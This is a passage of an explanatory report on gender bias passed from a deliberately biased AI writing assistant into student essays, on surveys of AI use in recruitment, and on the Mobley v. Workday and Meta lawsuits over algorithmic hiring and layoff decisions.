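| Suggested job fits the gender stereotype | 45.0% | 39.0% | 71.4% |

The biased assistant mainly changed the essays about women. Students who used it wrote less about women's independence and achievements, and suggested a mostly female occupation for 70% of the women, compared with 15% among students who used the neutral assistant. The neutral assistant's low score in the last row needs careful interpretation, because students who used it suggested mostly male occupations for about 60% of both the men and the women.

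The students submitted the final text themselves, but the paper doesn't report how much of it the model had written. They had to send the assistant at least three messages, and the rules didn't stop them from asking for a complete draft and editing it. The bias in the essays may therefore come from students who accepted the model's description of the graduate or from students who left its sentences in place, though the result for the graduate is much the same either way.

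The students reduced the bias. The gap in agentic sentences between men and women was 34.3 percentage points in career plans the model wrote alone and 24.2 in essays by students who used it. But none of the 42 students with the biased assistant reported anything unusual about its suggestions. Each had written about only one graduate, so they could not compare its suggestions for different graduates.

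The researchers deliberately made the assistant biased, so the experiment shows that people can pass on a strong bias but doesn't measure how much bias an ordinary assistant adds. Hossain and colleagues also describe two studies. In one, Wambsganss and colleagues found no gender bias in German students' peer reviews when the assistant's own suggestions showed none. In the other, Baumler and Daumé found that people still wrote stereotypical stories when a model suggested words that went against the stereotype. An unbiased assistant may therefore avoid adding bias without removing the writer's own.

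### How many employers use AI to judge people

Surveys suggest that AI is common in recruitment, but many come from companies with a commercial interest in the subject. HR Dive, a trade publication, reports that 65% of recruiters in a survey by Employ Inc., which sells recruitment software, used AI at work. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by Resume Builder, a CV-help website, in which 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. Tech Brew reports that about 90% of companies use AI in hiring but gives no source.

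These figures are not comparable, because one counts recruiters and the others count companies. "AI" can also mean very different things, so a recruiter who has a chatbot polish a job advertisement and one who has it rank applicants may both say they use it.

None of the figures concerns promotion, training or performance reviews. To estimate how many employees labels in prompts could affect, researchers would have to survey managers about whether they describe their staff to a language model before making such decisions, and which details they include.

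### Mobley v. Workday

Lawsuits can reveal information that companies would otherwise keep private. *Mobley v. Workday* is one of the first to challenge the use of AI in hiring, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). According to the law firm Maynard Nexsen, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who says he has depression and anxiety, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment software and that every employer rejected him. He claims that the software disadvantages applicants because of race, age and disability. Workday was not the employer, so he is suing it as the employers' "agent". The court allowed that theory to proceed in July 2024, according to the legal blog Law and the Workplace (2025).

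In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin let other applicants aged 40 or over join the age claim. Mobley had to meet only a low standard at this preliminary stage, and the judge did not decide whether any discrimination had occurred. More than 15,000 people have since joined.

On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up this group and to refuse wider classes that could include millions of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its main arguments:

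- there is no evidence that the software scored most of the people who joined;
- employers switch the features on, configure them and decide whom to reject;
- the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data that the plaintiffs obtained didn't include it;
- applicants describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that used the disputed features and nearly 500 that didn't.

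These are one side's claims, and the last is weak evidence either way. People who join a lawsuit over rejections will mostly report rejections, whichever software the employer used. A useful comparison would need the success rates, by age, of all applicants at both kinds of employer.

The missing age data is a more serious problem for the plaintiffs. Without it, nobody can calculate whether older applicants received lower scores.

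In the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, people usually followed the recommendation, which makes Workday's argument that employers make the decisions seem less reassuring. Lin wrote in 2025 that a low score could itself amount to a recommendation not to hire, according to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit*. Employers may also be held responsible. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports that since 1 October 2026 Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

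Lin will hear both of Workday's motions on 9 March 2027.

### Whether a language model is involved

The case may not concern a large language model. Workday's filing names three disputed features. Candidate Skills Match compares a CV with a job advertisement, Spotlight measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) describes Workday's products as AI and machine-learning tools that may score, rank or recommend candidates. *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), from the law firm Seyfarth, notes that the court mostly refers to an "AI recommendation system" without defining it. None of these sources describes the tools as using a language model.

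Mobley relies on adverse impact, which can arise even if a tool never receives anyone's age, so he also doesn't need to show that the software read a label. For example, software that rewards recently fashionable skills might rank older applicants lower on average. The outcome of his case would therefore not prove whether adding "58 years old" to a prompt changes a language model's recommendation.

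### Other cases and the missing rate

Wilson and colleagues mention an internal hiring tool at Amazon that unfairly disadvantaged women, but it became public in 2018, before companies used today's chatbots.

A 2026 lawsuit by Meta employees is closer to the manager's situation because it concerns existing staff. According to Tech Brew, they allege that Meta tracked their keystrokes, computer activity and use of AI, turned these into productivity scores and used the scores to choose whom to lay off. They say this affected people on medical or parental leave most. If the allegation is true, the scores harmed people because of their leave, even if no prompt mentioned it. The claims are still unproven, and Tech Brew doesn't say that a language model chose whom to lay off.

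The 15,000 people who joined the lawsuit against Workday are only those who came forward, so their number can't be used to calculate a rate among all the applicants its software scored. Bommasani and colleagues could calculate rates for screening algorithms because they had the applications and the applicants' ethnic groups, but their data didn't involve labels in prompts.

An employer could produce the missing evidence about its own managers by saving their prompts, the model's recommendations and the final decisions. It could then rerun the prompts with the labels swapped, as OpenAI did with names, and check how often managers had followed a recommendation that changed with the label.
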